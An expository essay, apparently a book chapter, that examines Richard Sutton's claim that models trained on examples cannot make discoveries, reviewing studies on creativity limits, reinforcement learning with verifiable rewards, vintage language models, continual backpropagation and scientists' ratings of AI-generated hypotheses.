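Suppose K is the set of all correct proofs in some formal system. A learner could win the game by proving that 1 + 1 = 2, then that 1 + 2 = 3, and so on forever. Every proof would be new and correct, but nobody would call any of them a discovery. The theorem therefore shows that learning from examples can produce new and correct outputs, but it doesn't show whether those outputs can be surprising or useful.

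The learner in the game also has advantages that a language model lacks. K is always on its list, its examples contain no errors, and it has unlimited computing power. It also has no limit on how many examples it can see before it succeeds. Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that some fixed number of examples is always enough for a finite list, but for an infinite list the number needed may have no upper bound.

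Kleinberg and Wei chose these assumptions to isolate the limits that come from incomplete information. An impossibility proof in this setting holds for any architecture, including a neural network, but it concerns the worst case, and real text may be easier to learn from. A proof that some learner can succeed shows only that success is possible in principle, and gives no reason to expect that backpropagation will find such a strategy.

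### Cropley's ceiling

In November 2025, David Cropley, a professor of engineering innovation, offered a mathematical argument much closer to Sutton's. The University of South Australia (2025) announced in a press release that large language models have a built-in limit on creativity and will never match the most creative people.

Cropley defines creativity as effectiveness multiplied by novelty. He then argues that in next-word prediction, more of one means less of the other. PsyPost's *A mathematical ceiling limits generative AI to amateur level creativity* explains this with the sentence "The cat sat on the …". "Mat" is the most probable ending, so it works well but is not novel. "Red wrench" is novel but makes no sense. If effectiveness E and novelty both run from 0 to 1, and novelty is simply 1 − E, then

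creativity = E × (1 − E).

An ending with E = 0.9 scores 0.09, and so does one with E = 0.1. The best possible score is 0.25, at E = 0.5. This is the ceiling that Mansfield (2025), in *Redefining AI Creativity Limits*, reported from the study. Cropley places it somewhere between amateur and professional human ability, according to Live Science's *Will AI ever be more creative than humans?*

The algebra is correct, but the ceiling comes entirely from the assumption that novelty and effectiveness add up to 1. Simonton's creativity score also multiplies originality by usefulness, but it treats them as separate, so an improbable idea that works can score 0.81. Whether an idea works depends on the world, and a model's probability for it is only a guess. For instance, a randomly chosen sum is extremely improbable, but a model that can add will still get it right.

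Judging novelty one word at a time is also misleading. If a model writes 100 words and gives each one a probability of 0.9, the probability of the whole passage is only about one in 38,000, so ordinary words can form a sentence that nobody has written before. The formula would limit human authors too, since anyone could estimate the probability of a novelist's next word and get a score no higher than 0.25. Cropley has described a real tension between the safe choice and the unusual one, but he hasn't shown that it limits what a model can write.

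### What next-token training misses

A better argument against next-token prediction concerns planning. *Roll the dice & look before you leap* (Nagarajan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) illustrates it with the joke "What kind of shoes do spies wear? Sneakers." Whoever writes the joke has to think of "sneakers" first, even though it comes last, because that word connects shoes with spies.

Sutton's difficulty with fiction was that nobody can check a text's originality against the whole internet. To measure this kind of creativity, they built small artificial tasks in which a program can check originality. In one, the model trains on triplets from a hidden family tree, each made up of two siblings followed by their parent, and must then produce new triplets of the same kind. In another, it must produce triangles in a network, and in two more, scrambled lists of links that would form a circle or a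 line if put in order. A model's score is the share of its outputs that are valid, absent from the training data and different from one another.

In the family task, the sensible method is to choose a parent and then pick two of its children. But in next-token training, the model always predicts the parent last, when both siblings are already visible, so it can learn to look up the parent they share. Once it has learned this shortcut, nothing in its training encourages it to choose the parent in advance, so it has to learn which children can follow which instead. With 100 parents who have 50 children each, a learner that plans needs to know 5,000 parent-child links, while one that doesn't must handle roughly 250,000 sibling pairs.

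The results matched this explanation. Nagarajan and colleagues trained Gemma, a language model with two billion weights, to predict several tokens at once as well as one at a time. This raised its score nearly fivefold on the family and triangle tasks. Diffusion models, which start from a blank sequence and fill in all the tokens over several rounds, scored up to five times as high as next-token models of similar size. The next-token models failed mostly by repeating their training data.

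The experiments also complicate Sutton's claim that novelty comes from the random choice of each token. Nagarajan and colleagues put a string of random characters before every training example, and a new one before every request. The model then produced varied and original outputs even when it always chose its most likely next token. They don't fully understand why this works. The random string may commit the model to one idea before it begins writing, so it doesn't have to allow for several ideas at every token.

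All these models, including the ones that did well, learned from examples alone, so the results are evidence against one way of training on examples, not against supervised learning in general. Nagarajan and colleagues describe the weakness as inefficient use of data and expect the gap to shrink as the training set grows. Their tasks required only new cases of a familiar pattern, and the study did not cover reinforcement learning or the kind of creativity that changes the rules of a field.

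### Outperforming the people in the data

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) showed in *Transcendence* that a model can imitate people and still outperform all of them, a result they called transcendence. They trained small language models on written records of human chess games, without giving them the rules, the players' ratings or a picture of the board. One model trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, and another on games by players rated up to 1300. At a temperature close to zero, both played at a level of about 1500.

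A model can outplay the players it learned from by taking a kind of majority vote among them. Suppose that in some position each player finds the best move 40% of the time and otherwise makes one of six blunders, each 10% of the time. A model that copies these frequencies also finds the best move 40% of the time. Lowering its temperature to nearly zero makes it always choose the most common move, which is the best one. But if the players all make the same blunder 60% of the time, the low-temperature model will make it every time. Zhang and colleagues proved that in their setting a model can't beat the best player it learned from without lowering the temperature. A third model, trained on players rated up to 1500, failed to surpass them, probably because their moves were less varied.

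So the model played better than the players it learned from without testing any of its moves, which is evidence against the idea that imitators can't surpass their sources. But it did so by avoiding those players' mistakes, and Zhang and colleagues cautioned that this was not evidence of solutions a human expert could not have found. The model's outputs at low temperatures were familiar, as Sutton's argument requires.

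A follow-up study came closer to new knowledge. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) invented a world of fictional people and places and had simulated experts write about it. When the experts made independent errors, the majority effect let a model trained on the writing of 100 experts, who each knew only 20% of the facts, answer more than 80% of questions correctly. In another experiment, the experts wrote more often about subjects they knew, and with enough experts the model answered almost every question correctly.

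The hardest questions required two facts, and no single expert knew both. One expert might know who founded a company and another where that person was born, but neither could say where the company's founder was born. The model answered 34% of these questions correctly, compared with 20% for a simple guessing method. When it wrote out the intermediate step, it got more than 60% right. The correct answers were new to every expert, though they only joined two facts already in the training data. Abreu and colleagues acknowledge that their framework doesn't cover the discovery of new skills.

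François Fleuret, a machine-learning researcher, replied more broadly to Sutton, pointing out that models learn the distribution of people who had new ideas. The training data includes papers that were original when they were written, so a model that predicts them well may learn something about how people work from what they know to new ideas. This is a good answer to Sutton's premise that whatever comes from the data cannot be novel, because a model can learn from the data a way of finding ideas that the data doesn't contain.

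It is harder to say how much a model can learn this way. Original ideas make up a small part of all text, and published papers usually present the finished idea without the failed attempts. Researchers also tested those ideas before publishing them. A model that imitated only their hunches would have wrong ones too, so it would still need a way to find out which were right.

### Rare successes and imperfect tests

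Suppose a model attempts to prove an open conjecture, and one attempt in 10,000 is a correct new proof. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 10,000 attempts is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000 ≈ 63%.

With 30,000 attempts, the chance of at least one correct proof rises to about 95%. Researchers call this chance pass@k, where k is the number of attempts. But a high pass@k is of little use to someone who can't tell which proof is correct, because an attempt picked at random will still be wrong 9,999 times out of 10,000.

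Now add a verifier that accepts every correct proof but also accepts 1% of the wrong ones. Among 10,000 attempts, it will accept on average one correct proof and about 100 wrong ones, so only about one accepted proof in 100 is correct. More attempts don't improve that proportion, because they add wrong proofs as fast as right ones. If the verifier accepts only one wrong proof in a million, it will let through an average of 0.01 wrong proofs, and about 99 in 100 accepted proofs will be correct. In general, if a fraction r of attempts are correct and the verifier accepts a fraction f of wrong ones,

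share of accepted proofs that are correct = r / (r + (1 − r) × f).

The model matters here as much as the verifier. If the model improves tenfold, so that one attempt in 1,000 is correct, the 1% verifier's accepted proofs are right about 9% of the time. Keeping the original model and making the verifier ten times stricter gives the same 9%. When successes are rare, the reliability of accepted proofs depends on how r compares with f. Sutton is right that evaluation can turn an almost useless stream of guesses into reliable results, but learning from examples can produce a better generator, which makes the same verifier more useful.

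In mathematics, a proof checker such as Lean can make f extremely small. In other fields, people often have to combine several weaker tests. Two independent tests that each accept 1% of wrong answers would together accept one in 10,000, so about half of the accepted answers in this example would be correct. A third such test would raise the correct share to about 99%. But the tests have to make their mistakes on different answers, and experts often miss the same subtle errors.

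## Experiments on how models are trained

How often a model's guesses are right depends on its training, so researchers have changed the training and measured what the model can find. To test pre-training alone, they can train a model only on text from before a certain date, then check whether it can produce later discoveries. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed a demanding version in February 2026, according to Science and Technology Daily's *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (2026), a Chinese newspaper article on whether AI can make breakthroughs like Einstein's. He suggested training a model on what people knew in 1911 and testing whether it could arrive at general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915.

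### Models that know only the past

Materials scientists ran a much easier test of this kind before today's chatbots existed. In *Unsupervised word embeddings capture latent knowledge from materials science literature*, Tshitoyan, Dagdelen and colleagues (2019) trained a small network only to predict which words appear near each other in about 3.3 million scientific abstracts. The training gave each word a list of 200 numbers, with similar lists for words that occur in similar contexts. The network treated chemical formulas as words, so the researchers could rank materials by how similar each formula's list was to the list for "thermoelectric", the term for a material that turns heat into electricity. Some formulas ranked high even though no abstract had connected them with this property.

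To test whether these were real predictions, they trained a separate network for each cut-off year from 2001 to 2018, using only abstracts from before that year. Over the next five years, the chance that scientists would study a material as a thermoelectric was on average eight times as high for a network's top 50 picks as for untried materials chosen at random. The network trained on abstracts from before 2009 ranked CuGaTe₂ in its top five. Researchers first reported it as a thermoelectric in 2012, and it turned out to be one of the best.

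The factor of eight slightly overstates the network's success. It measures which materials scientists chose to study, not which ones worked, and random materials are a weak baseline. The factor drops to three when the comparison is limited to random materials with a band gap, an electronic property that most thermoelectrics need. Physical calculations provide a better check. Among 7,663 compounds that the abstracts had never linked to thermoelectricity, the network's top ten had an average calculated power factor (one component of thermoelectric quality) 3.6 times that of the whole group and 2.4 times that of known thermoelectrics.

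Narrowing 7,663 compounds to ten takes nearly ten bits of selection, which the network supplied without any reward or experiment. Its ranking is also a crude judgement of which materials are promising, and so counts against Sutton's premise that supervised learning gives a model no way to evaluate anything. But it took calculations and laboratory work to establish which of the shortlisted materials were any good.

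Language models with early cut-off dates, often called vintage models, could in principle do more than rank a list. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) trained one of the largest, the 13-billion-weight talkie, on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. In *Introducing talkie*, they suggested testing such models on later inventions, such as Igor Sikorsky's 1935 helicopter patent and Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computable numbers, but began with simpler tests. In one, they measured how improbable short descriptions of nearly 5,000 historical events were under the model. Descriptions of events after 1930 were less probable, especially for events in the 1950s and 1960s.

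In another experiment, they gave vintage models a few examples of programs in Python, a language invented about sixty years after the cut-off, and asked them to write new ones. Each model had 100 attempts at every problem, and automatic tests identified the correct programs. All the successes were one-line programs or small changes to an example. In the most interesting one, the problem supplied a function that encoded a message by shifting each letter five places forward, and talkie correctly wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus sign. The change was tiny, but talkie's training data contained almost nothing like code.

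Michael Hla, an independent researcher, trained a model called Machina Mirabilis on text from before 1900, then described to it observations such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. He also gave it the thought experiment about a falling lift that helped lead Einstein to general relativity. According to Science and Technology Daily, which drew on a feature in *Nature*, the model once produced the suggestion that light breaks up into many independent pulses. This is close to the light quanta that Einstein proposed in 1905. The model did not develop the suggestion, and most of its other answers imitated the language of old physics without explaining the observations.

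This looks like what Sutton describes, a good novelty that appears by chance and "flickers away". Someone who already knew the right answer had to notice it. Hla had also chosen the observations that turned out to matter, and physicists of the time took much longer to work out which ones those were.

### Weak models and leaked text

The failures of vintage models to derive results such as quantum theory are weak evidence against pre-training, because the models are poor at much easier tasks. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) compared several of them, including Hla's under the name GPT-1900, with their own vintage model. On multiple-choice questions in grade-school science, where guessing gets about a quarter right, the basic version of GPT-1900 scored 37%, Talkie 56% and a small modern model 77%. A fine-tuned GPT-1900 correctly recalled only about 6% of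 the historical events from its own period.

Part of the trouble is that there is far less old text than web text, and it exists on paper, so computers have to transcribe it from scans, which introduces many errors. Levine and colleagues found that training on conventionally scanned text gave only 30% of the performance that the same computing power achieved on human transcriptions. Simple cleaning raised this to about 70%. They estimated in April 2026 that they could collect over a trillion tokens, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT, so later models may make a fairer test.

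Successes are also hard to interpret, because later text can leak into the training data. Levine and colleagues filtered out documents with signs of a later date, but talkie still produced information about the United Nations and the division of Germany. Luo and colleagues traced one leak in their own data to library dating. Libraries often date a journal by the year it began, so a volume from the 1960s can be labeled as a document from before 1913. Their model learned about the American Civil Rights Act of 1964 this way. Later volumes of a long-running physics journal could also add relativity to the training data.

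The measured leaks were small. Luo and colleagues asked the models about more than a thousand events after each cut-off, and the worst performer, talkie, had some correct information about 0.9% of them, or roughly nine events. But a low average doesn't rule out a leak about the particular discovery someone is testing for, and a single leaked page could be enough to spoil that test.

Fine-tuning can also introduce later ideas into a model. GPT-1900 learned to answer questions by training on responses that a modern language model had written freely, and talkie's developers used a modern model to grade its answers. Either method could pass on later ideas without mentioning a later event, so it is harder to credit the remark about pulses of light to the pre-1900 text. Luo and colleagues tried to prevent this by limiting their training answers to words from a pre-1913 source passage, plus a short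 list of common words such as "the".

In *The Einstein Test* (*Communications of the ACM*, 2026), Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues proposed a stricter procedure. A committee of experts would choose a historical breakthrough without telling the system's developers in advance, then assemble everything known before it and exclude anything that came after. Keeping the target secret would stop developers from steering a model towards a famous result. Benrimoh and colleagues acknowledge that preparing the data would be very laborious.

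Simulated data avoid the problem of leaks altogether. Sendhil Mullainathan, who co-wrote the theorem on generating new strings from examples, and his colleagues trained a model on the orbits of invented planetary systems that all obeyed Newton's laws. According to Science and Technology Daily, the model learned something about the orbits but never found the single law behind them. When the researchers looked for the law of gravity it was using, they got a different and wrong one for each system. The model seems to be in much the same position as the learner in the earlier theorem, which can be right about new cases without identifying the rule that produces them. That may be good enough for predicting the next point of an orbit, but it isn't for physics, since the discovery was that one law covers all the systems.

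### Whether reinforcement learning adds anything new

The leading models of 2026 were also trained with RLVR, which rewards them for answers that pass an automatic check. If Sutton is right about evaluation, this is the stage that should enable a model to find things it could not find before. Researchers disagree about whether it does. RLVR might instead make the model quicker to produce solutions it would have reached anyway after enough attempts.

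They test this with pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. Suppose a base model solves problem A 40% of the time and problem B 2% of the time. After RLVR, it solves A 90% of the time and never solves B. With one attempt at each problem, the base model averages 21% and the trained model 45%. With 100 attempts at each, the base model is almost certain to solve A and has an 87% chance of solving B, for an average of 93%. The trained model solves only A and scores 50%. RLVR has made the model more reliable but reduced the range of problems it can solve.

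In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue and colleagues (2025) found this pattern across mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. Most of their comparisons used Qwen models with 7 to 32 billion weights. The RL-trained models did better on a single attempt, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On a set of university-level science and mathematics problems called Minerva, the largest base model led by about nine percentage points at 128 attempts. The researchers also gave both versions of a smaller model 1,024 attempts at each of the 30 problems in a 2024 American mathematics competition. Both versions solved 19 problems. The base model solved another four, and the RL-trained model solved none that the base model had missed.

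At high values of k, a model can get the right answer by luck. Answers in that competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the solutions to some of the hardest problems and found that, for most of them, at least one correct answer was backed by valid reasoning. The pattern also held in programming, where a random guess has almost no chance of passing the tests.

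They concluded that the abilities of their RL-trained models came from the base model and were limited by it. Distillation, which is supervised learning on solutions written by a stronger model, did extend a model's range. This fits poorly with a simple contrast between supervised learning that copies and reinforcement learning that discovers. However, distillation passed on methods that the stronger model already had, and it doesn't explain how the stronger model got them.

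### Why rare solutions get lost

RLVR can reward only what the model writes. Suppose the model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts and training allows eight attempts each time the problem comes up. The chance of at least one success is about 0.08% in one round of eight attempts and about 1.6% over 20 rounds. When all eight attempts fail, each scores exactly the group average, so in the simple form of RLVR the problem has no effect on the weights.

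Meanwhile, training on other problems does change the weights, and this can make the rare solution even rarer. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) attributes the loss to problems near the edge of the base model's ability, where training can commit the model to a wrong approach before it has sampled the right one. This might happen, for example, when training reinforces an approach that works well on easier problems until the model rarely tries the unusual approach that a harder problem needs. The paper proposes a method for preserving rare solutions, but states that it "does not discover solution modes absent from the base model".

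Making more attempts helps when a solution is only slightly out of reach. About 10,000 attempts would give a good chance of finding the solution in the example, and a large training run could make that many. If each attempt had a one-in-a-billion chance, this one problem would take about a billion attempts. Go programs that learned by playing against themselves had less of this difficulty, because one side wins every game, so every game provides something to reinforce. An open conjecture offers no partial success to reinforce unless someone breaks it into easier problems.

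However, training can make a model likely to find a long solution even if it has never produced the whole solution before. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) points out that the chance of success shrinks exponentially with the number of steps. If a proof needs 30 steps and the model gets each one right half the time, it will succeed about once in a billion attempts. If training on shorter problems raises the success rate to 90% per step, it will succeed about once in 24 attempts. The training only made each step more reliable, but in practice the model can now prove a theorem that it couldn't prove before.

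Two studies from 2025 tested versions of this idea. In *ProRL*, Liu and colleagues at Nvidia trained a model with 1.5 billion weights on 136,000 problems in mathematics, programming, science and logic. They trained it for more than 2,000 steps, much longer than was usual. The model learned to solve some kinds of puzzle that the starting model had failed no matter how many attempts it was given. When the models were given many attempts at each problem, the gains were greatest where the starting model had been weakest. On some mathematics benchmarks where the starting model was already strong, the range of problems the trained model could solve stayed the same or narrowed, much as Yue and colleagues had found.

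Yuan and colleagues, in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, had more control over what the model knew beforehand. They invented functions that rearrange strings of letters, gave them meaningless names, and taught a model each function separately. They then used reinforcement learning on problems that required two functions in a row. The model went on to solve problems that combined more than two, which this training had not included. It didn't learn to do this when they instead used supervised learning on correct solutions to the two-function problems. This is some of the best experimental support for Sutton's preference for learning from trial and reward over imitation, though the model still needed supervised learning to acquire the individual functions.

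Work in 2026 has narrowed the disagreement. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked individual problems through training, with 256 attempts at each. The model learned to solve some problems that the base model had never solved, but stopped solving others that the base model had. As training continued, the losses increasingly cancelled the gains, so the overall score could fall even while the model was learning to solve new problems. Much of the damage came from continuing to train on problems the model could already solve. Updating the model only on problems it had failed in all eight attempts raised pass@256 above the base model's score. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) likewise argues that training on the right sequence of problems can enable a model to solve problems its base model can't.

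These gains depend on what "never solved" means. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts on average will fail 256 times in a row about 77% of the time, so the base model may already have been able to solve some of the new problems. But a language model gives every possible text a probability above zero, so with unlimited attempts any base model would eventually produce every proof. Saying that the base model could already solve a problem is therefore uninformative unless the number of attempts is limited. The relevant test for discovery is whether a solution turns up within the number of attempts that somebody can realistically make and check.

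Not every experiment finds a trade-off. Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, tracked a model with one billion weights through 13 stages of training on grade-school mathematics. Its score rose from 58.0% to 61.3% on the first attempt and from 94.5% to 96.9% with 256 attempts. They take this as evidence that the model could already produce nearly all the solutions, which is reasonable given the initial 94.5%. But the experiment is a poor test of whether RLVR can add solutions, because that high starting score left few to add.

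Their other result bears more directly on Sutton's argument. They planted mistakes in worked solutions and trained simple classifiers, called probes, to detect the mistakes from the model's internal activity. Given a flawed example and a sound one, a probe picked out the flawed one roughly 80% to 84% of the time, and this hardly changed over the 13 stages. So the model's internal activity contained some information about whether reasoning was sound, and rewarding correct answers didn't improve it. A probe can find information that the model doesn't use, so this doesn't show that the model checks its own work. It does suggest that the external check used in RLVR changes which answer the model gives first without improving its internal ability to tell sound reasoning from flawed reasoning.

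In Sutton's terms, pre-training supplied most of the useful variation in these experiments, while RLVR evaluated it and kept the successes. His theory predicts roughly this division of labour, except that he gives the imitation stage little credit for producing anything both new and good. All of these models were far smaller than the leading ones of 2026, so the point at which a base model overtakes its RL-trained version may differ in larger models.

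### Continual backpropagation

Sutton's own remedy, continual backpropagation, is a more fundamental change than adding a reward at the end of training. It keeps renewing the random variation that an ordinary network gets only from its starting weights.

The starting weights have to be random because if two neurons in the same layer begin with the same connections, backpropagation calculates the same change for both at every step, and they stay identical. Random weights make each neuron respond to something slightly different, so the network starts with a large stock of candidate features, and training develops the useful ones. Over a long period, this stock shrinks. Some neurons come to output zero for every input, and in common types of network such neurons receive no corrections, so they never recover. Others become duplicates of each other, and some weights grow so large that small corrections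 barely affect them.

Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia, Sutton and colleagues demonstrated the effect in *Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, published in *Nature* in 2024. In one experiment, a network had to learn to tell apart two kinds of object in photographs, then two other kinds, and so on through thousands of pairs. The pairs were about equally hard on average, so a network that could still learn should have scored about as well on later pairs as on early ones. In a 2023 preprint of the work, accuracy under ordinary backpropagation fell from 89% on an early pair to 77% on the 2,000th, about the same as a linear model, which has no hidden layers.

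Another experiment trained a standard image-recognition network, adding five new categories at a time until there were 100. At first the network did better than one retrained from scratch at each stage, because it could build on what it had learned. After about 40 categories the advantage began to disappear, and by the end its accuracy was about five percentage points lower than the retrained network's. A simulated four-legged robot that learned to walk by a standard reinforcement learning method also got worse over long training, so a reward signal doesn't protect a network from losing plasticity.

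Continual backpropagation adds a small amount of replacement to ordinary training:

1. The program updates all the weights by backpropagation as usual.
2. It scores each hidden neuron by the size of its output multiplied by the total size of its outgoing weights, averaged over recent steps. A neuron with an output of 2 and outgoing weights of 0.5 and −0.3 scores 2 × 0.8 = 1.6. One with an output of 0.1 and the same weights scores 0.08.
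3. Among neurons older than a set age, it occasionally picks the one with the lowest score and gives it new random incoming weights.
4. It sets that neuron's outgoing weights to zero, so the replacement doesn't disturb what the network already does, and protects the neuron from removal until it has had time to become useful.

Replacing neurons slowly was enough to keep the networks learning. In the experiment with 100 categories, a layer of 512 neurons had about one replaced every 200 updates. Shrinking the weights slightly at each step also helped, especially when combined with random noise, but some popular techniques, such as dropout, made the problem worse. The group concluded that only methods that keep adding diversity preserve plasticity indefinitely.

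As Sutton says, the procedure is a small case of variation, evaluation and selective retention inside a network. But the evaluation measures how much a neuron contributes to the network's current output, and in the image tasks that output had to match labels that people had supplied. The experiments showed that fresh variation keeps a network able to learn things people already know. They could not test whether it also helps a network discover anything new.

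### OaK and Oak Lab

Continual learning is one part of a larger design that Sutton calls OaK, short for Options and Knowledge. In the abstract for his NeurIPS talk *The Oak Architecture*, he argues that the AI industry has "lost its way" and describes an agent that learns from reward and plans with its own model of the world. Every part of the agent keeps learning, and each weight has its own learning rate, which the agent adjusts by checking how well its learning carries over to new experience.

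The agent would also invent its own concepts, in five steps. For example, a household robot might first learn a new feature that detects whether a door is open. It then sets itself the subtask of opening the door, and learns an "option", a way of behaving that ends when the door opens. Next it learns a model of the option, which predicts where the robot will be and how much reward it will have collected by then. Finally it uses that model to plan, so it can plan to open the door and then fetch the cup without working out every movement of its arm. The new abilities provide material for further features, and the cycle repeats.

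If this worked, it would answer much of Sutton's criticism of language models, because the agent would have goals and could test its ideas against what happened. But the agent would need a source of reward suited to science. A robot can measure whether a door is open, but it is much less obvious what it should measure to tell whether a new concept in biology is good.

Sutton wants learning to continue after release because of what he and Khurram Javed, a former student, called the "big world hypothesis" in 2024. They argued that in many problems the world is so much larger than the agent that no agent could store the best response to every situation, so it has to approximate and keep adjusting to the part of the world it is in. This fits research well, since a laboratory's latest results are missing from any earlier training data. A language model with fixed weights can still take those results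 as input or look them up, though it is less clear that this works for the kind of skill a scientist builds up over years with one instrument or one class of problem than for a fact that fits on a page.

Javed and Sutton also co-founded Oak Lab in Toronto after leaving Keen Technologies, programmer John Carmack's AI company. BetaKit's *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab* reported that they hope to build an agent that runs on 20 watts, roughly what a human brain uses. A single chip used to train language models can draw 700 watts or more. Sutton called current deep-learning methods "weak and inefficient" and said they need "fundamentally new ideas", according to The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab*.

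Sutton says the full design is not yet possible. The Decoder reported him as saying that OaK depends on algorithms that can learn continually and stably without forgetting what they learned before. The Decoder's *Richard Sutton says the AI industry has lost its way* lists loss of plasticity and "catastrophic forgetting", in which new learning overwrites old, as separate obstacles. Continual backpropagation was a remedy for loss of plasticity. The *Nature* experiments provided little evidence about forgetting, because the test with pairs of objects scored each network only on its current pair, and the test with 100 categories kept the earlier images in the training data.

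## Experiments on whether models can produce and judge research ideas

No automatic check can establish whether a research idea is worth pursuing, so researchers who study AI-generated ideas have mostly asked scientists to rate them. The ratings bear on both halves of Sutton's argument because they indicate whether a model's ideas are new and varied, and provide a standard for testing whether a model can tell good ideas from bad ones.

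### From rating ideas to carrying them out

Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024), in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, ran an early comparison of human and AI research ideas. They recruited more than 100 natural language processing researchers to write ideas and to review ideas without knowing whether a person or a model had produced them. According to the article *When LLMs Propose Research Ideas*, the AI ideas came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. All the ideas concerned seven topics in prompting, the wording of requests to language models. The Decoder reported that the AI ideas scored higher for novelty than the experts' ideas in nearly 300 reviews. The highest novelty scores went to AI ideas that a person had picked from the model's output. The AI ideas scored slightly lower on feasibility, but the survey *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (2026) describes that difference as not statistically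 significant.

If the reviewers were right, a language model had produced ideas that were more novel than the experts' and about as practical, which Sutton's argument about outputs rules out. But the reviewers had judged only plans. In a follow-up study, *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) recruited 43 researchers to carry out randomly assigned ideas. Each spent more than 100 hours on the project and wrote a short paper, which other experts reviewed blind. Scores fell significantly more for the AI ideas than for the human ideas on every measure, including novelty. The AI ideas lost their lead, and the human ideas scored higher on many measures.

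The reviewers had overrated the AI ideas, and this became clear only after people tried them. This is good evidence that Sutton is right to emphasize testing, though it concerns one model from 2024 and one narrow field.

### Hypotheses from 26 models

In June 2026, Bao, Wu and colleagues published a much larger study, *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*. They collected 121,640 preprints (papers posted online before peer review), of which 68% were in biology, 20% in medicine, 9% in social science and 3% in chemistry. They left out the preprint server arXiv, partly because language models train heavily on its papers.

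For each paper, a language model extracted the background, the puzzle the scientists had set out to solve, and their hypothesis. In one example, the background describes lenders who make a group of poor borrowers jointly responsible for each member's loan. The puzzle is why these borrowers repay more often than similar people who borrow alone. The human hypothesis is that group members watch and pressure one another. Bao and colleagues gave 26 models only the background and the puzzle, and asked them for hypotheses. They discarded any case where a sentence in the background was too similar to the human hypothesis.

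They then invited 112,101 of the papers' authors to take part. About 6% (6,749) did, and 5,259 of these supplied the 25,139 usable sets of ratings. Each scientist received five AI hypotheses about the puzzle in their own paper and rated them from 1 to 9 for novelty, feasibility, probability of being true and willingness to adopt the idea. Participants first had to pass a short test on what these criteria meant. The participants were similar to the scientists who ignored the invitation in age, publications, citations and past use of AI, but they may still have felt differently about AI.

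Nineteen of the models were ordinary chat models, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, and they tended to suggest similar hypotheses for the same puzzle. Bao and colleagues measured this by converting each hypothesis into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning and comparing the lists. The five reasoning models and two web-searching "deep research" agents differed more from one another, from the chat models and from the scientists. The number of weights in a model did not fully explain the difference. It is unclear from the data whether reasoning models cover a wider or narrower range of ideas than people do.

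Reasoning models are trained with RLVR, but their more varied ideas need not conflict with the experiments in which RLVR reduced the range of problems a model could solve. Those experiments compared the same model before and after RLVR, whereas Bao and colleagues compared different models, and the extra variety could come from the reasoning models' long chains of reasoning. Either way, the chat models' narrow range is a problem for Sutton's second step as well as his third. He grants that generative models supply variation, but asking nineteen models for a hypothesis yields far fewer than nineteen different ideas.

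The scientists who rated the hypotheses saw little of this repetition, because the researchers picked the five hypotheses for each paper that differed most from one another, with at least two from chat models and two from the reasoning group. The ratings therefore cover a more varied set of ideas than a user would normally get.

### Missing null hypotheses

Bao and colleagues also looked for null hypotheses, which state that an effect or relationship does not exist. For the lending puzzle, a null hypothesis might be that joint responsibility makes no difference to repayment, because the lenders who use it also choose their borrowers more carefully. A null hypothesis can be important when everyone expects an effect. In 1887, Albert Michelson and Edward Morley failed to detect the Earth's motion through the ether, the substance that physicists believed carried light, which helped prepare the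 way for relativity.

The scientists in the sample seldom proposed null hypotheses, and all 26 models proposed them even less often. Searching the web did not help. Bao and colleagues write in their abstract that no model proposes null hypotheses spontaneously, but they measured only a lower rate than the scientists'.

They suggest that models rarely propose null hypotheses because few appear in their training data. Journals prefer positive findings, so failed experiments tend to go unpublished. A model therefore learns little about which plausible ideas turned out to be wrong, whereas a scientist in the field often knows this from experience or from colleagues.

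In a separate analysis of about 39 million papers in medicine and social science, Bao and colleagues found that the share of abstracts without any null finding had been falling before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and rose afterwards. They attribute the rise to the use of language models. This before-and-after comparison is weak evidence for that, since much else changed in science over the same period, including the end of the rush of pandemic research.

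### What a rating measures

The scientists in the study liked ideas that resembled their own. When an idea was 0.1 closer to a scientist's own hypothesis, on a similarity scale where 1 means identical, the scientist rated it about 0.34 points higher for probability and 0.23 higher for feasibility, but 0.32 lower for novelty. Between two equally novel, feasible and probable ideas, scientists were also about 0.13 points more willing to adopt the one that was 0.1 closer to their own.

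The scientists' willingness to adopt an idea was most strongly associated with how probable they thought it was. It rose by 0.31 points for each one-point increase in the probability rating, compared with 0.13 for feasibility and 0.12 for novelty. Favoring probable ideas is reasonable when deciding how to spend a year's grant money, but it makes willingness to adopt a poor measure of discovery, because surprising ideas look improbable beforehand. Simonton's formula scores useful ideas highest when nobody could have foreseen their usefulness, and these scientists would probably have rated many such ideas lower.

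Authors are well placed to judge ideas about their own subject, but these authors had just published a different answer to the same puzzle. Frequently cited scientists were less willing to adopt the AI ideas, even though they did not rate them lower for quality. Scientists' judgments of ideas also shifted over time in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025), a study with 57 researchers and 7,182 ratings.

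The average ratings in every field were near the middle of the scale, and social science had the lowest for novelty, feasibility and probability of being true. Bao and colleagues suspect that models do worse where scholars disagree, because there is no consensus to imitate. The ratings are enough to reject the idea that models produce only copies and nonsense, but they don't show that a model discovered anything, because they are opinions and nobody tested the hypotheses.

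### Making a model forget

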